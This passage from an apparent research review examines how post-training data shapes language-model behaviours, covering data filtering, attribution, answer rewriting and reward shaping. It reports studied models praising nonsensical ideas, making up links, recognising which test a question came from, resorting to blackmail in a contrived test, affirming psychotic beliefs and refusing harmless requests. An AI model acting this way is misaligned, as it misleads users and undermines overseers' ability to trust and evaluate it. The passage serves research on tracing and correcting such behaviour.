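- **Reward shaping** subtracts a feature's score *s* from the reward, so that *r*′ = *r* − λ*s*, and the model gains nothing by expressing that feature. Reversing the sign encourages a feature instead.
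- **Activation steering** shifts the model's internal activations during training so that it has less to learn from the pair.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the behaviour during training and leaves it out afterwards.

Only reward shaping fairly consistently made the model refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and it kept much of DPO's gain in accuracy. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve results. Activation steering towards refusal could weaken the model's internal direction for refusing, though a version that steered the rejected answers worked better.

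Ai2 describes this as tracing a regression to individual training examples, which is true in the sense that anyone can open Dolci and read the pairs that carry the signal. But nobody retrained a model without one particular pair, and removing one would probably change nothing because so many others are similar. The causal evidence comes from changing the training signal for many pairs at once. Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* took a similar approach. It matched a change in OLMo 2's behaviour to preference pairs by comparing activations, then checked the match by editing the data and retraining.

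The narrower behaviors were harder to prevent. After DPO, the model praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, made up links when asked about sensitive topics, recognized which test a question came from, and wrote fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent all four, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically reliable. When they removed the preference pairs that matched the fan fiction, the tendency to write it still grew during DPO. They then found a much larger cluster of similar stories among Olmo's example answers, and they suspect that other preference pairs strengthened a tendency the model had learned in that earlier stage. An auditor who searched only the preference pairs would have blamed the matching pairs and missed the example answers.

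In their work on formatting, they tried to stop the model from learning one habit at a time, such as bold text, but often reduced emojis, tables and dashes as well. Some of their classifiers for bold text seem to have responded to decorated writing of any kind. Classifiers for moral judgments could have the same problem. If a classifier meant to detect strictness about promises responded to a stern tone instead, removing the pairs it picked out would make the model gentler without changing what it condemns.

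### When removing the examples makes no difference

An example answer shows the model exactly what to write, so it might seem easier to trace than a preference pair. In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tested whether removing the highest-scoring answers would remove a behaviour.

The researchers first built a test case in which they knew the source of the misbehavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, with 6,000 harmless examples. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

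| Method of choosing | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe (a simple classifier of activations) | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

Filtering with EK-FAC, which is meant to pick the examples that matter most, removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method did but left twice as much misbehaviour. Having a model read the examples worked best.

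The same methods mostly failed on more ordinary data. Rosser and Lee trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 example answers from that model's real training data. They studied seven behaviours, three of which border on moral judgment: referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, presenting both sides of an issue, and leaning liberal. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest for a behaviour and retrained the model. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. For instance, only about 0.2% of the examples tell the user that their feelings or concerns are valid, but removing the top 10% did not make the model say this less often.

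One apparent exception came from removing the examples that a probe linked to ethical frameworks, after which the model referred to such frameworks less often. But it also scored like a model without this training on every other behaviour, so the removal seems to have spoiled the training as a whole. Measuring only the ethical behaviour would have made the removal look successful.

Training only on coding problems brought out all the behaviours except refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of them as part of an AI assistant's character, and that any assistant training brings them out. The model had already seen a lot of instruction-following text before this training. Filtering worked somewhat better when they repeated the test for two behaviours, starting from an earlier version that hadn't seen that text. They also used a compressed form of training on 1%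 of the data, so the results might differ with the full process.

Refusal was the only behaviour in the study with an identifiable source among the example answers. Removing the top examples for refusal reduced it, and adding them to the coding problems brought it back.

### Changing who wrote the answers

Google DeepMind's researchers ran into the same problem with Gemini. Their *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* found that most of the model's safety-relevant traits seemed to come from pretraining combined with example answers, not from reinforcement learning. Filtering the answers often failed to remove bad traits, even though this finding suggested it would work. In June 2026, their *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examined three of these traits: expressing distress after repeated criticism, doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived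 test.

The researchers trained two copies of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's example data. One copy was trained on Olmo's original answers, which other models had written, and the other on new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The copy trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date and blackmailed, while the other largely didn't. Since the prompts were identical, the difference must have come from the answers.

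They then mixed the two sets of answers. On 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Does the model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Largely not |
| None, because the prompts were dropped | Gemini's | Yes |

Blackmail showed the same pattern, with 540 prompts that led to role-play. In both cases, a small set of answers was enough to produce or prevent the trait, but deleting that set had almost no effect. Without the date prompts, the model seems to have generalized from Gemini's other answers. Training on Olmo's answers to the date prompts made it behave differently.

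By the leave-one-out standard, even a group of 734 answers about dates was not the source of the trait. Google DeepMind points out that attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a little data, which is the wrong measure when any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour. The experiment shows this overdetermination problem in a real model. It also shows a way to find a source behind the training data, like the style guide that all the contractors followed. Researchers can change what the answers have in common by using a different model to write them.

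Distress hardly depended on which model wrote the answers, but it fell when the prompts changed. By contrast, using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts was enough to increase blackmail. All 89 prompts came from a safety dataset, and at least one of the models had refused each of them. The researchers still don't know which features of the answers carry these traits.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

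Luo, Wang and colleagues compared these interventions directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They used EK-FAC to rank example answers by their influence on a behaviour, selected 2.5% of the data, and either deleted those examples, doubled their weight or replaced their answers. They retrained from the same starting model each time, with the data in the same order.

The main behaviour studied was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in those examples to abstain made the models abstain more, and rewriting them to answer had the opposite effect. These effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples.

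They repeated the test for refusing harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The table gives scores on two sets of harmful requests, where higher means safer. The selected examples are those that EK-FAC ranked as most supportive of refusal.

| Change to the examples | Jailbreak prompts, selected | Jailbreak prompts, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
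| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

If the influence scores were right, deleting the selected examples should have weakened refusal more than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight should have strengthened it, but neither happened. Rewriting examples had large effects, but some of them depended little on which examples were selected. On the jailbreak prompts, rewriting random examples to comply weakened refusal almost as much as rewriting selected ones, while on HarmBench the selection mattered a lot. Rewriting examples to refuse also lowered the score on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252.

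Koh and Liang's formula for an altered example gives a reason to expect rewriting an answer to have a stronger effect than deleting it. An answer the model has learned well has a small gradient, so deleting it changes little, but a replacement to which the model assigns low probability has a large gradient. Reversing the label on a preference pair with a large margin likewise replaces a small gradient with a large one.

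This also limits what we can learn about sources from a successful rewrite. Suppose the log-odds of "wrong" in the promise case are 2.1, deleting 100 example replies about promises lowers them to 2.0, and rewriting those replies to excuse the woman instead lowers them to −1.5. A developer who wants a more lenient model now knows which replies to change. But the original replies contributed only about 0.1 to the log-odds, so the fall to −1.5 doesn't show that they produced the verdict.

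### From refusals and values to verdicts

Refusal is a poor proxy for moral judgment because a model can refuse to help with something it would call permissible, or condemn a broken promise while helping the woman write an apology. Refusals also have distinctive wording and come largely from safety data, which may be why filtering could remove them. Condemnation of broken promises is common in ordinary text, so a verdict of "wrong" is more likely to resemble the habits that remained after filtering. An unusual verdict, such as one that excuses the woman if she reads the poems aloud at the grave, might be easier to filter out, as refusals were.

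The work closest to moral content is *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a July 2026 study that followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training stages. The researchers asked the model 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other, and ranked 265 values by how strongly its answers favoured them. The rankings changed most during training on the final set of example answers and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Example answers moved the model towards safety-related values and DPO moved it back, which agrees with what Bhalla and colleagues found about Dolci.

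However, much of this reflected refusals. For some values, the answers that best expressed the value were mostly refusals, and in many models the ranking of values closely followed the tendency to refuse. After the researchers rewrote the questions to avoid refusals, the changes in values were still partly related to that tendency. A study meant to trace moral values could therefore easily trace caution instead. Anyone investigating the promise verdict should check that it doesn't simply change with the model's refusal rate.

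*Where Do LLM Values Come From* also shows why preference labels can mislead about the direction in which training changes a model. Running DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data made the model less safe, even though the preferred answers in that data are generally safer than the rejected ones. The researchers explain that even the preferred answers were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. Similarly, a model that firmly condemns a broken promise might become more lenient after training on pairs that prefer "probably wrong" to "perfectly fine". An auditor who counted how often the labels favour the stricter answer would wrongly expect the model to become stricter.

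Another model had learned to go along with a user's psychotic beliefs. In the pair with the highest attribution score, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, which seems to explain the behaviour. But in the pair with the lowest score, the preferred response was a refusal, and the ranking didn't show why the model hadn't learned to refuse instead. To explain a model's verdict, an investigator needs to know the combined effect of the pairs. A 1% sample of these datasets gave similar predictions to the full datasets about how the model's values would change, which suggests that the effect came from pairs throughout the data.

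Bhatia and colleagues found that example answers quickly changed a model's stance on immigration. They compared two whole datasets, one of them written by GPT-3.5. That comparison is closer to changing who wrote the answers than to deleting a few of them, so the finding need not conflict with Rosser and Lee's failures.

A similar experiment could test the promise verdict with modest resources. A developer would train one copy of a model on coding examples alone and ask it about the promise. If it still answers "wrong", the verdict doesn't need example answers about promises. The developer would then train two more copies, one without the promise prompts and one with those prompts answered by a model that tends to excuse broken promises. If dropping the prompts changes nothing but the new answers flip the verdict, then changing the answers to those prompts would be a good way to change the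 verdict. The original verdict, however, would come from the rest of the training, and perhaps from the model that wrote the other answers, whose training data may be secret.
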